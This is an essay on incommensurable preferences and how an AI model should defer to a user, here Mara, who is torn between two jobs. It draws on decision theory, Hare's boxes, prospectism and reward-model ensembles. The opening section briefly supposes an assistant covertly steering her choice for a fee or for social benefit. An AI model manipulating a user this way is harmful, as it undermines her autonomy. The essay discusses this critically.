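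According to *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, a robot's influence can be permissible if it serves the user's goals, if it is open, and if the user knows enough to refuse and is free to do so. In version two, the first condition excludes very little, since either job would serve Mara's goals. The other two would require the assistant to tell her that it favours the job abroad and why, including any fee, and to let her say no without trying to persuade her again.

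*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) starts from a similar idea, the philosopher Robert Noggle's account of manipulation as covert influence that bypasses reason and undermines autonomy. It also points out that steering someone away from a considered personal choice can be good for society and still be paternalistic. For example, if Mara's home town were short of people with her skills, covertly persuading her to stay might benefit the town, but the choice would be less her own.

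Kanwal and Tran extend the approach of Carroll and colleagues to influence that builds up over years. They treat alignment as controlling how an AI system affects the way people's preferences develop, and would limit its influence relative to a baseline. They also want people to endorse the changes on reflection. Endorsement is a weak test if it comes only afterwards, since Bob the believer would endorse what happened to him. It would be a stronger test if Mara approved the kind of influence beforehand, for example by asking the assistant to argue for whichever job she seemed to be neglecting.

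A limit on influence also needs a baseline, and Mara's assistant has no obvious one. It has to mention one of the jobs first, and Kanwal and Tran themselves hold that no design is neutral. The assistant could toss a coin to decide the order. In version one, this would not make her answer more accurate, because whichever job came first could still sway her. In version two, the order might still affect her choice, but the coin toss would at least prevent the assistant from picking an order that served its own ends or its maker's.

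## Telling an unknown preference from an absent one

The assistant needs a way to find out which version of Mara's choice it faces, because that determines whether it should rely on a prediction, average her answers or refuse to steer her. But some philosophers think that no options are ever unranked, and if they are right, version two never occurs.

### The case that everything is ranked

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) argue from ordinary inferences. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. If the papers were unranked, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. The inference seems equally safe with "interesting", "beautifully" and any other word that allows more and less. Other relations don't support it. If a carburettor is not part of a computer, nobody infers that the computer is part of the carburettor.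 Dorr and colleagues conclude that when two things can be compared using such a word, either one ranks higher or they are tied.

Someone who believes in gaps could answer that we call one paper "as good as" another only when we take for granted that they can be ranked. Dorr and colleagues test this with a sentence such as "even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she'll only get an A-minus". The sentence sounds fine even to someone who suspects that the papers are unranked. If the answer were right, it should sound wrong to them, much as "even if Sue stops smoking" sounds wrong to anyone who knows that Sue never smoked. The answer would also undermine the small-improvement test, because its steps use the same words and so would take for granted the ranking that the test is meant to disprove.

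Another of their arguments uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity: if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. This is a problem for version two. Suppose the job abroad is unranked against staying at every salary from 60,000 to 80,000 euros, and first counts as a good job at 70,000. If staying is also a good job, it is better than the job abroad at 69,999 euros. If it isn't, the job abroad at 70,000 is better than staying. Either way, the jobs are ranked at one of those salaries, which contradicts the assumption. To avoid this, a defender of gaps must reject the principle or deny that there is an exact salary at which a job becomes good. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to the arguments based on Strong Monotonicity and defend the possibility of incomparable values.

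Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, extend the argument to preferences. They hold that to prefer one thing to another is to like it more. It sounds incoherent to say that someone likes vanilla more than chocolate but doesn't prefer it, and the natural translations of "I prefer tea to coffee" into Irish, Mandarin, Hindi and Finnish all use a comparative. If people always like one of two things more or like both equally, then everyone's preferences are complete, including those of irrational people. On this view, version two describes a preference Mara doesn't know she has as the absence of a preference.

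The argument depends on how we use ordinary comparative words, and Dorr and colleagues allow that people can introduce new expressions that don't follow the same rules. We could call one job "securely better" than another if it is better on every acceptable weighting of excitement against friends. This relation can leave some pairs of jobs unranked, possibly including Mara's. The dispute is then about whether anything else ranks her jobs, and whether anyone could know that ranking.

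### A hidden ranking or a vague one

Epistemicism is the view that some further fact ranks the two options, but we cannot know how. On this view, as the salary falls from 80,000 to 60,000 euros, the job abroad goes from better than staying to worse at an exact point that Mara cannot locate. The apparent gap is only the range of salaries in which she can't tell which option is better.

The best argument for epistemicism concerns the ends of that range. If the jobs really are unranked within it, something should explain why it starts at 60,000 euros and stops at 80,000. Epistemicists can explain both ends by the limits of what Mara knows about her own good, and they need only one exact turning point instead of two. But this is a small advantage, because it is just as hard to explain why the turning point should be at, say, 71,304 euros.

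Choices like the one between sorbet and pie are harder for epistemicists to explain, because the person seems to know exactly how both taste to her. They can reply that people often can't detect small differences in their own enjoyment. That is true, but it explains this case only if the difference is small.

John Broome argues instead that "better" is vague. Within the range, the job abroad is a borderline case of being better, as a man with thinning hair is a borderline case of being bald, and there need be no hidden fact about whether it is better. Broome starts from the fact that the range seems to have blurred edges. Near the top, staying is clearly not better than the job abroad, but it is unclear whether the job abroad is better than staying. According to Broome's "collapsing principle", if A is not better than B, and it is not clearly false that B is better than A, then B is better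 than A. The job abroad would then be better, which contradicts the assumption that this was unclear. A true gap therefore cannot have blurred edges, so Broome concludes that the whole range is vague.

Dorr and colleagues also deny that there are gaps and treat apparent ones as borderline cases, but they reject this principle. They imagine sculptors soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, at a moment when it is unclear whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not clearly false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The principle then implies that the statue is heavier, so it must include some of the crown. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue, so the statue can't include all of the crown. The principle therefore implies that only part of the crown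 belongs to the statue, which is absurd. Other philosophers have tried to repair the principle, but Dorr and colleagues find the repaired versions less plausible than the claim that there are no gaps.

If epistemicism is true, the settling rationale never applies, because Mara's options are never unranked. The evidence rationale is also weaker than in version one, where Mara knew what she wanted, because here she may not. Suppose the job abroad is equally likely to be 10 better or 10 worse for her than staying. Asking her would be worth 5 if she never erred, but only 0.5 if she were right 55% of the time, so even a slightly burdensome message might not be worth sending. An assistant that had read ten years of her messages might estimate her hidden preference better than she could. The main reason left for asking her would be her standing to decide.

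Vagueness weakens the settling rationale less. If there is no hidden fact, the assistant has nothing to discover, and someone still has to draw the line. Mara's choice can do that, just as a court's ruling can settle whether a borderline vehicle counts as a lorry. But Chang wants more than this, since she accepts that one may toss a coin when a vague word leaves the answer open.

Moon (2018), in *Value Incommensurability and Practical Reason*, allows that some apparent gaps in a ranking are genuine while others only reflect ignorance. One of his examples is a diner who can afford either a carpaccio starter or a cannoli dessert, knows both well and still can't say which is better. Moon argues that people in such cases are usually unsure whether there is a ranking they can't see or none at all, and that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell.

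*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) compares the same views and adopts Chang's as a way of asking questions about AI safety, not as the correct theory. It discusses a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face recognition system to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs. Of the members the system wrongly matched, 40% were people of colour. Amazon's researchers replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a risky use. Dobbe and colleagues see this as partly a dispute about what "safe" means. They want the people a system affects to be able to object while developers design, train and deploy it. That may suit a public system that takes years to build, but Mara's assistant needs an answer before the offer expires.

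### What one choice reveals

Wang calls the machine's version of this difficulty the Identification Problem. Suppose he chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. He may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or deliberated until he came to prefer it. The record of his choice is the same in each case, so an AI trained on such records can't tell whether it has learned something he values.

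Wang thinks this matters even if experts agree about ethics. They might all be certain that no exact weighting of fairness against efficiency is correct, and a system that needs an exact weighting could not represent that view. He adds that we would distrust Sartre's student if his choice had seemed easy to him, and might distrust a machine for the same reason. The point about experts seems stronger because it identifies an error in the machine, whereas people's distrust might fade as they got used to such machines.

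Some common techniques can't reliably detect hard choices, though they appear to. Pareto optimisation, the test the liver analysts applied, keeps every undominated option. Wang points out that if the options were preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, it would keep both, even though nobody finds that choice hard. It would also keep both fruit bundles from his earlier example, whether the shopper was exactly indifferent between them or had no ranking.

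Another candidate is entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the options. An even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 10/90 split has about 0.47. Wang objects that a model may split its probabilities evenly because the options are unranked, because they are equal, or because it is uncertain. Entropy can also be low when the options are unranked. If the assistant is 99% sure that Mara would drift into the job abroad, the entropy of its prediction is 0.08 bits, even though she has no preference.

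An assistant that can do more than observe a single choice has better evidence. It can ask what happens after a small improvement to one option, and it can learn more about Mara.

| How the jobs compare for Mara | After a small rise for one job | After the assistant learns more about her |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equal | The rise decides | Still equal |
| One is better, but the assistant doesn't know which | The assistant is usually still unsure | It becomes clearer which is better |
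| Unranked | Still unranked | Still unranked |

The small-improvement test does not help an assistant that is merely uncertain. If the assistant doesn't know whether the job abroad is worth 10 or −8 to Mara, an extra thousand euros will hardly change that. Further evidence about her should eventually favour one job in version one and keep favouring neither in version two. The difference may take a long time to appear, because someone's messages can contain little evidence of a real preference.

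Epistemicists can add that a ranking nobody can discover would always look the same as no ranking. This is less of a problem for the assistant than for the philosopher, because once further evidence can't reveal which job is better, the assistant has no reason to gather more, whether or not a hidden ranking exists.

### Reward models that must agree

Wang suggests a design that could at least represent unranked options. It draws on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare an undecided person to a jury whose members each have a complete ranking. In Wang's version, the jurors are reward models, each scoring the options with its own weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the system prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the system is indifferent.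 If the models disagree, the system reports a hard choice.

Suppose the job abroad scores 9 for excitement and 3 for friends, while staying scores 4 and 8. One model gives excitement a weight of 0.4 and friends 0.6, and a second model reverses those weights. An extra thousand euros adds 0.2 to a job's total in both models.

| Option | Total with a weight of 0.4 | Total with a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
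| Job abroad | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Job abroad with the rise | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Staying | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Staying with the rise | 6.6 | 5.8 |

The two models rank the original jobs differently, and a rise for either job doesn't change this. But both rank each job higher with the rise than without it. The pair therefore passes the small-improvement test, which no single model could do. The gap also has limits, as it should. If either job paid 6,000 euros more, both models would rank it first. If Mara had two offers of the same post in identical offices, both models would score them equally, and an extra thousand euros on one would decide the choice.

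Wang presents the idea as a concept and has not tested it. He expects such a system to be slower and more expensive than an ordinary one.

A deeper limitation is that the design can't distinguish an unknown weight from one that doesn't exist. Suppose Mara has an exact weight, but the assistant doesn't know whether it is 0.4 or 0.6. The table and the disagreement between the models would be the same, even though this is version one. Wang recognises the difference in principle. He contrasts his proposal with robust optimisation, which assumes that there is a correct set of weights and allows for uncertainty about it, whereas his group of models assumes that no single set is correct. But the designers supply this assumption, and the models' scores can't confirm it.

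The group can also report a hard choice where there is none. Suppose a shopper values each apple at exactly 3 and each orange at exactly 2. She is indifferent between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges, because both bundles total 17. If the system includes one model that assigns apples a value of 3.2 and another that assigns them 2.8, the first scores the bundle with more apples higher and the second scores it lower. The system then reports a hard choice, although she would prefer either bundle if it had one more orange. To avoid this error, the designers would need to know beforehand which weights each person accepts.

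### Learning two utility functions from choices

Benavoli and colleagues show how a machine could learn about such a person from her choices if she can select more than one option. In their example, each option is a point on a scale from 1 to 9, and the person has two hidden utility functions.

| Options offered | Scores on the first function | Scores on the second function | What she selects |
|---|---|---|---|
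| 2.8 and 6.8 | 7.25 and 9.47 | 1.79 and 3.05 | Only 6.8 |
| 5.2 and 6.8 | 9.1 and 9.47 | 8.88 and 3.05 | Both |

She selects only 6.8 in the first case because it scores higher on both functions. In the second case, each option scores higher on one function, so she selects both. The machine narrows down the possible curves as it did in the risotto example. After 100 choices among 60 options, it had again recovered only the order in which each function ranks the options.

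Letting her select both options has an advantage over forced comparisons, which would make her choose between 5.2 and 6.8 and so make her look inconsistent or mistaken. When she selects both, the machine can infer that her two functions conflict there. With enough such answers, it can work out where each function rises and falls without her having to describe them.

However, the example assumes that she has exactly two utility functions, that she never errs, and that no two options tie on either function. It also assumes that she selects both options only when her functions conflict. If she sometimes selected both because she was tired or didn't care, the machine would infer conflicts that did not exist.

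The result is also only an order, so the machine can't infer from it how much of one value she would give up for the other. Going from 5.2 to 6.8 seems to involve a large loss on the second function for a small gain on the first, but her choices don't reveal those sizes. The machine therefore can't determine which weights she would accept, and Wang's group of models requires those weights. The machine also treats every conflict as a hard choice, so it would treat the Holocaust and the cake as unranked too.

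In the other case that Benavoli and colleagues model, a person selects both options because she has a single utility function but can't notice small differences in utility. Suppose she notices only differences greater than 1. The job abroad is worth 0 to her, staying is worth 0.6, and the job abroad with a rise is worth 1.2. She notices that the rise improves the job abroad, but she notices no difference between staying and either version of that job. Her answers therefore pass the small-improvement test even though one function ranks all three options.

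Adding a rise for staying reveals the difference. If staying with a rise is worth 1.8, she will notice that it beats the original job abroad. She will notice a winner in at least one comparison whenever she notices both rises. Each rise is then worth more than 1, so together they are worth more than 2. The improved job abroad's lead over staying and improved staying's lead over the original job abroad add up to the same total, so at least one of them must be greater than 1. In version two, Mara sees no winner in either comparison, so this model cannot describe her.

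An epistemicist can answer that people don't have one fixed limit on how precisely they can compare options. Mara can compare two salaries for the same job much more precisely than two different jobs. This is plausible, so asking about rises on both sides rules out one kind of hidden ranking but not every kind.

Questions about small improvements would still be useful to a designer. Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" button to surveys would work, because most people don't know the concept and can't reliably tell it from indifference or uncertainty. Relying on a few trained experts would make the data less representative. Questions about small improvements avoid the unfamiliar word, but they work only if people see the change as an improvement, and many of Reuter and Messerli's participants did not.

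### Language models

A language model can easily write that a choice is hard. Wang argues that when a model recommends Lisbon or Barcelona, it is predicting what someone making the decision would write, not weighing objectives of its own. He accepts that a model could in theory learn to predict which options people find incommensurable, but thinks this would be very different from deliberating about them. The difference may not matter much for deference. Mara's assistant needs to recognise when her reasons don't settle a choice, and it can do that without finding the choice hard itself. Wang's practical doubt is more serious, because the data needed to train such a model rarely distinguish unranked options from equal or uncertain ones.

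The studies that Wang reviews do not test whether language models can identify incommensurable options. Some measure such things as models' risk aversion or inconsistency over time, using methods from economics that assume a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Others give models moral dilemmas and record which side they take, or ask when a model should use its discretion. In one of these, Buyl and colleagues define the cases that call for discretion as those in which principles conflict. But a principle of maximising apples conflicts with one of maximising oranges over the two fruit bundles, whether or not the bundles are ranked. Wang concludes that no study has shown that language models can identify incommensurable options.

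*An incommensurability benchmark?*, a forum post, proposes that someone build a sort of Turing test for incommensurability, but reports no results. It responds to Anthropic's remark that people still have an advantage in research judgment, including choosing which problems matter, and suggests that such choices may involve incommensurable values.

A test could start with cases where the right answer is known. Suppose Mara has two job offers, and the test adds a thousand euros to one of them. If the offers are otherwise identical, the assistant should choose the better-paid one. If she has told the assistant which job she prefers, it should follow that preference. If she has a preference but hasn't revealed it, the assistant should ask. If she has explained that neither job is better and that a small rise for either would not change this, the assistant should leave the choice to her and not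 treat her answer as a preference she had all along.

Counting how often the assistant asks would not be enough, because it might ask in both of the last two cases. The test would also have to examine what the assistant asks and how it uses the answers. If Mara has already explained that she has no preference, asking her again which job she prefers would suggest that the assistant still mistakes version two for version one.

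## Choices that are both uncertain and unranked

Most real choices involve both uncertainty and incommensurability. Mara's assistant may not know how much she cares about exciting work, and even if it knew everything about her, some pairs of jobs might still be unranked. Wang notes that even if Sartre's student had predicted exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how much better off his mother would be if he stayed, he could still have faced a hard choice.

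### What the assistant doesn't know and what Mara hasn't settled

Suppose again that the job abroad scores 9 for excitement and 3 for friends, while staying scores 4 and 8. Mara finds a range of weights for excitement acceptable and has no exact weight within it. The assistant doesn't know her range, so it considers three possibilities.

| What Mara may be like | Chance | Weights on excitement she accepts | Lead of the job abroad |
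|---|---|---|---|
| Adventurous | 40% | 0.6 to 0.8 | 1 to 3 |
| Torn | 40% | 0.4 to 0.6 | −1 to 1 |
| Settled | 20% | 0.2 to 0.4 | −3 to −1 |

The chances represent what the assistant doesn't know, and the ranges represent what Mara herself leaves open. Further evidence can change the chances but not the ranges.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, similarly represents value with a set of functions. If a person also lacks exact probabilities, Schoenfield pairs each acceptable probability assignment with each value function.

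An ordinary system would replace each range with one number, such as its midpoint. The job abroad then leads by 2, 0 or −2, for an average of 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the assistant accepts it. But if Mara is torn, the midpoint is zero, and the system can't distinguish her from two other people. One gives excitement a weight of exactly 0.5, so the jobs are equal for her and an extra thousand euros on either would decide the choice. The other has an exact weight that is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, so asking her is worth 0.5. If Mara is torn, an extra thousand euros would not decide her choice, and asking her is not worth 0.5.

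### Two boxes and a dollar

The best-known puzzle about mixed cases comes from Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*. With Mara as the person choosing, it runs as follows.

1. Mara has no preference between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and an extra dollar with either would not change this.
2. A coin toss determines which voucher goes in the left box and which in the right. Mara can't see inside.
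3. Someone adds a dollar to the right box while she watches.
4. She may take one box home.

She is obviously permitted to take the right box, and there is an argument that she is required to. The right box gives her a dollar, and nothing she knows favours the left box, since each voucher is equally likely to be in either.

The other argument is that she may take either box. If the skiing voucher is in the right box, she is choosing between skiing with a dollar and the beach. If the beach voucher is there, she is choosing between the beach with a dollar and skiing. She has no preference in either case, so she knows that she would not prefer the right box if she could see inside. It seems odd that she has to take the right box just because she can't see what is in it.

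Hare cautiously favours taking the dollar. His rule, prospectism, allows an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one complete ranking that fits Mara's incomplete preferences. Suppose one ranking scores skiing 100 and the beach 60, another reverses these scores, and a dollar is worth 1. On both rankings, the right box is worth ½ × 101 + ½ × 61 = 81 and the left box is worth 80. The right box also has the higher expected utility on every other such ranking, because both boxes offer the same chances of each holiday and only the right one adds a dollar. Prospectism therefore forbids the left box.

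Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, identifies four principles that cannot all be true if people may have unranked options.

- **Neutrality:** a person should be indifferent between two options that offer the same outcomes with the same chances.
- **Strict dominance:** she should prefer an option that is certain to turn out better.
- **Sensitivity to sweetening:** if she is indifferent between two options, anything she prefers to one she should also prefer to the other.
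- **Never worse:** she need not prefer one option to another if it cannot turn out better.

Neutrality implies that Mara should be indifferent between the boxes before anyone adds the dollar. Strict dominance implies that she should prefer the right box with the dollar to the same box without it. Sensitivity to sweetening then implies that she should prefer the right box with the dollar to the left box, which contradicts the last principle. The two sides disagree mainly about the first and last principles.

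### The case for taking either box

Schoenfield argues that expected value matters only as a means of getting things of actual value. If Mara is certain that neither box contains something better than the other, a rule that requires her to take the right-hand box reflects an "expected-value fetish". Schoenfield gives the example of a donor who must drive either east or west to deliver cash. One direction leads to a free-meals programme and the other to a school arts programme, but she has forgotten which is which. The two gifts would be on a par. She sees a traveller carrying a heavy suitcase east in the heat, and she could give him a lift if she drove that way. Schoenfield concludes that the donor may still drive west.

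Many people will find this hard to accept, because the lift would help the traveller wherever the money went. Schoenfield replies that intuitions about the case differ, and that driving west might show bad character even if it is permissible. She adds that treating "better" as vague doesn't solve the problem, because a rule would still definitely require the donor to drive east even though neither result was definitely better.

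In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield defend a similar principle. In their example, a charity gives someone who has lost everything in a fire a voucher for either a suit shop or a casual clothes shop. A coin toss determines which voucher goes in which box, and the right box also contains a dollar. If the coin lands heads, both boxes contain a suit. Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue against the argument that only the dollar distinguishes the boxes.

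| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Suit-shop voucher, suit and dollar | Casual voucher and dollar |
| Left box | Casual voucher and suit | Suit-shop voucher |

A suit with casual clothes is far better for this person than anything else, so he should take the left box. But if he counts the contents separately, both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right box has a dollar. Bales and colleagues conclude that he should compare whole outcomes. Their conclusion defeats one argument for taking the dollar in Hare's case, but not prospectism itself, which already requires scoring whole outcomes. It also matters that the suit is worth more with one voucher than with the other, whereas Mara's dollar slightly improves either holiday.

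Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* finds these arguments for taking either box inconclusive but raises a different problem for prospectism. Suppose Mara can pay ten cents for the box with the dollar, or roll a die for free and get that box unless she rolls a one, in which case she gets the other box. Paying leaves her with 90 cents for certain, while rolling gives her about 83 cents on average and the same chances of each holiday. Prospectism therefore requires her to pay. But in five cases out of six, rolling would give her the same holiday and save her ten cents, and in the sixth it would give her something no worse. This objection is better than the original because Mara now has a reason to choose the option that prospectism forbids.

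### The case for taking the dollar

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply to the argument about what Mara would think if she could see inside. Suppose she can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, and she knows she would prefer one of the bets to not betting if she could see the result. It doesn't follow that she may bet now, so knowing something about her informed preferences isn't always enough to justify a choice.

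Francis and Gustafsson also apply the puzzle to careers. A person has no preference between being a lawyer, which pays more, and being a poet, which is more fulfilling. One gamble gives an even chance of each career, and another gives the same chances with an extra dollar of salary. The second gamble is better for income and equally good for fulfilment, and they argue that this is enough reason to prefer it. They say that ignoring this reason because neither career is better overall would be an "overall-ranking fetish". Schoenfield makes much the same charge against the other side.

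In another of their examples, a person chooses between a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday and a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse than the certain job in both respects. The person might therefore reasonably prefer the certain job to the gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's possible results. The off-switch example in which deferring lowered both of Mara's expected scores has the same structure.

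Their positive argument starts with an apple, an orange and poison. If a fair coin decides whether someone gets the apple or the poison, she should not care if the two are swapped between heads and tails. The same is true of the orange and the poison. The table has three equally likely cases, and each line after the first differs from the one above by one such swap.

| Gamble | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
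|---|---|---|---|
| First | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Second | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Third | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Fourth | Orange | Apple | Poison |

If each swap makes no difference, the first and fourth gambles are equally good. They give the same result in the third case, so we can ignore it. In the remaining cases, they differ only by a swap of the apple and the orange, so the person shouldn't care about that swap either, even if the two fruits are unranked. Adding a dollar to both outcomes of one gamble then makes it the better one. Someone who defends taking either box has to reject one of these steps, most likely the first, since anyone who thinks it matters what the other box would have contained can deny that such swaps are always harmless.

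The case for taking the dollar seems stronger for an assistant with many users. Suppose a thousand people in Mara's position each rely on an assistant. If the assistants all take the right box, about 500 people go skiing, about 500 go to the beach, and everyone gets a dollar. If they all take the left box, about the same numbers go on each holiday and nobody gets a dollar. None of these people could say that she would have preferred the other box, but there is no obvious reason to design the assistant to give up the money.

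### Choosing before Mara can answer

Now suppose that Mara is torn between the two jobs and is on a long flight. The assistant has two links that expire before she lands. One accepts the job abroad and the other renews her present contract, but a software fault has hidden which is which, so each link is equally likely to lead to either job. Link 1 also adds a thousand euros a year to the pay for whichever job it leads to. This rise adds 0.2 to the job's total, so link 1's expected score is 0.2 higher than link 2's on every weight Mara accepts.

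The assistant doesn't have to resolve the philosophical dispute. It should use link 1, which both sides allow, rather than link 2, which only one side allows. Moon takes a related approach to people who can't tell whether their options are unranked or have a ranking they can't discover. He proposes a second-order rule, which he compares to dominance, for choosing between the norms that would apply in each case.

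If the odds are uneven, prospectism may not require the rise. Suppose link 1 has a 70% chance of leading abroad. With a weight of 0.6 on excitement, link 1 scores 6.5 and link 2 scores 5.9, but with a weight of 0.4, link 1 scores 5.9 and link 2 scores 6.1. Because the better link depends on the weight, prospectism allows either. With these numbers, it requires link 1 only when the chance is between 40% and 60%. Bales and colleagues think this counts against prospectism, because the case for taking free money didn't seem to depend on exact odds. But the links now differ in more than money, since one is more likely to send Mara abroad, and she doesn't rank going abroad against staying. Link 1 is still permissible on both views, so the advice to the assistant is the same.

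An assistant can also create this kind of problem by acting too early. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Brian Hedden in which someone on Monday adds $50 to either a safari or a scuba holiday, and on Tuesday chooses which holiday to take. If she adds the money to the safari and then goes scuba diving, she has wasted $50 that she could have added to the scuba holiday. Bradley thinks this would be irrational even though she doesn't prefer the safari with the money to the scuba holiday without it. He therefore denies that an option is always permissible when the chooser prefers no alternative to it. Similarly, if Mara's assistant can negotiate only one pay rise, it should ask her which job she will take before it negotiates.

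### What another fact is worth

Good's theorem, which explains why a machine should value free information, assumes that the agent uses a single utility function before and after it learns something. Without that assumption, free information can do harm. Suppose Mara opens both of Hare's boxes before choosing. She has no preference between them, so she picks one at random. She still has an even chance of each holiday, but she gets the dollar only half the time, whereas she would have got it for certain by taking the right-hand box unopened. On every complete ranking of the holidays, opening the boxes first lowers her expected result by half a dollar.

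Under prospectism, she may not take the left box when she can't see inside, but she may take either box once she can. More information therefore doesn't always reduce the number of permissible options.

The same thing can happen when the assistant asks Mara which job to take. Compared with accepting without asking, her answer gains 1 to 3 points if she is settled, which adds 0.2 to 0.6 points on average. But if she is torn, she might stay, which loses a point with a weight of 0.6 and gains a point with 0.4. If a torn Mara would always stay, asking scores between 0.2 points lower and 1 point higher than accepting on average, depending on the weights. The usual proof that asking is never worse than not asking fails here because it assumes that her answer follows the same ranking the assistant uses to evaluate it.

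One remedy is to choose a single acceptable ranking and use it throughout. Bradley describes proposals in which a person identifies with one way of completing her preferences and so avoids wasting the $50. Mara can do this for herself, but if her assistant did it for her, it would be deciding how much her friends should matter relative to exciting work.

A better remedy is for the assistant to learn Mara's preference without handing her the choice. Suppose it asks only whether she already prefers one of the jobs. It declines the job abroad if she would rather stay, and otherwise accepts it, as it would have done without asking. Asking then gains 0.2 to 0.6 on every acceptable weighting, because the answer changes the plan only when all her rankings favor the change. The same approach works for the boxes if Mara decides beforehand to take the dollar unless she finds she prefers what is in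 the other box. As in the original off-switch game, the argument depends on her answers being accurate enough and the question not being too burdensome.

The evidence rationale therefore still gives the assistant a reason to ask for facts that could rank the options. But it can't explain why the assistant should let Mara choose once it knows she is torn.

### A procedure for mixed choices

We can combine these results into a procedure. It is a synthesis, and none of the works discussed proposes it as a whole.

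1. **Exclude options that are certainly worse.** The assistant drops any option that another available option beats on every acceptable ranking, whatever the missing facts turn out to be. This follows from preferences Mara already has, so it needs neither rationale for deference.
2. **Ask for facts that could exclude more.** The evidence rationale supports this step when the answer could change the plan and is likely to be worth the burden of asking.
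3. **Hand over what remains, described as unranked.** The settling rationale explains how Mara's choice can decide the matter, and her standing explains why the choice should be hers.
4. **Fix a default in case she doesn't reply.** The settling rationale supports a default she can reverse. The evidence rationale supports the option she probably prefers, but only if she may have a preference.

Suppose Mara can accept the job abroad directly or through a recruiter, who would take a thousand euros a year from her pay. In step 1, the assistant rules out going through the recruiter. Accepting directly and staying both remain, because the assistant doesn't yet know whether she is adventurous, torn or settled.

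In step 2, the assistant asks Mara whether she already prefers one of the options. Asking is worth at least 0.2 on every acceptable weighting, so the assistant should ask if the message burdens her by less than that. If the burden is between 0.2 and 0.6, asking is worthwhile on some of her acceptable weightings but not on others. Mara replies that she has thought about it for weeks, prefers neither option, and wouldn't change her mind if a thousand euros were added to either one. The assistant can now treat her as torn, though she might be mistaken about herself.

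The assistant still needs to ask the foreign employer, rather than Mara, whether she could work from home one week a month. If she could, the job's score for friends might rise from 3 to 5. The job abroad would then lead by 0.2 with a weight of 0.4 and by 1.8 with a weight of 0.6, making it better on every weighting she accepts. The assistant writes to the employer, who refuses, so the jobs remain unranked.

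In step 3, the assistant sends her both contracts and explains that it has found nothing that makes either job better for her overall. If it called the jobs equal instead, she might think that a small pay rise should decide between them. If it said it was still unsure which she preferred, she might keep looking for a preference she doesn't have.

In step 4, the assistant explains in the same message that it will accept the job abroad on Friday if she doesn't reply, because she can still withdraw for a week afterward. If she couldn't withdraw, the assistant should ask for more time or ask her to choose the default herself.

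The assistant can usually stop after step 1 when choosing a toaster and pick any of the remaining ones. For a career, the procedure depends on the assistant having roughly the right ranges. If it thought she accepted only weights from 0.55 to 0.6, it would wrongly conclude that the job abroad was better and never give her the choice.

On Thursday, Mara replies that she will go. The assistant accepts the job for her and records her choice, but doesn't conclude that she had always given excitement a weight above 0.5. If another offer arrives next year, the assistant should ask whether she has since committed herself to exciting work.
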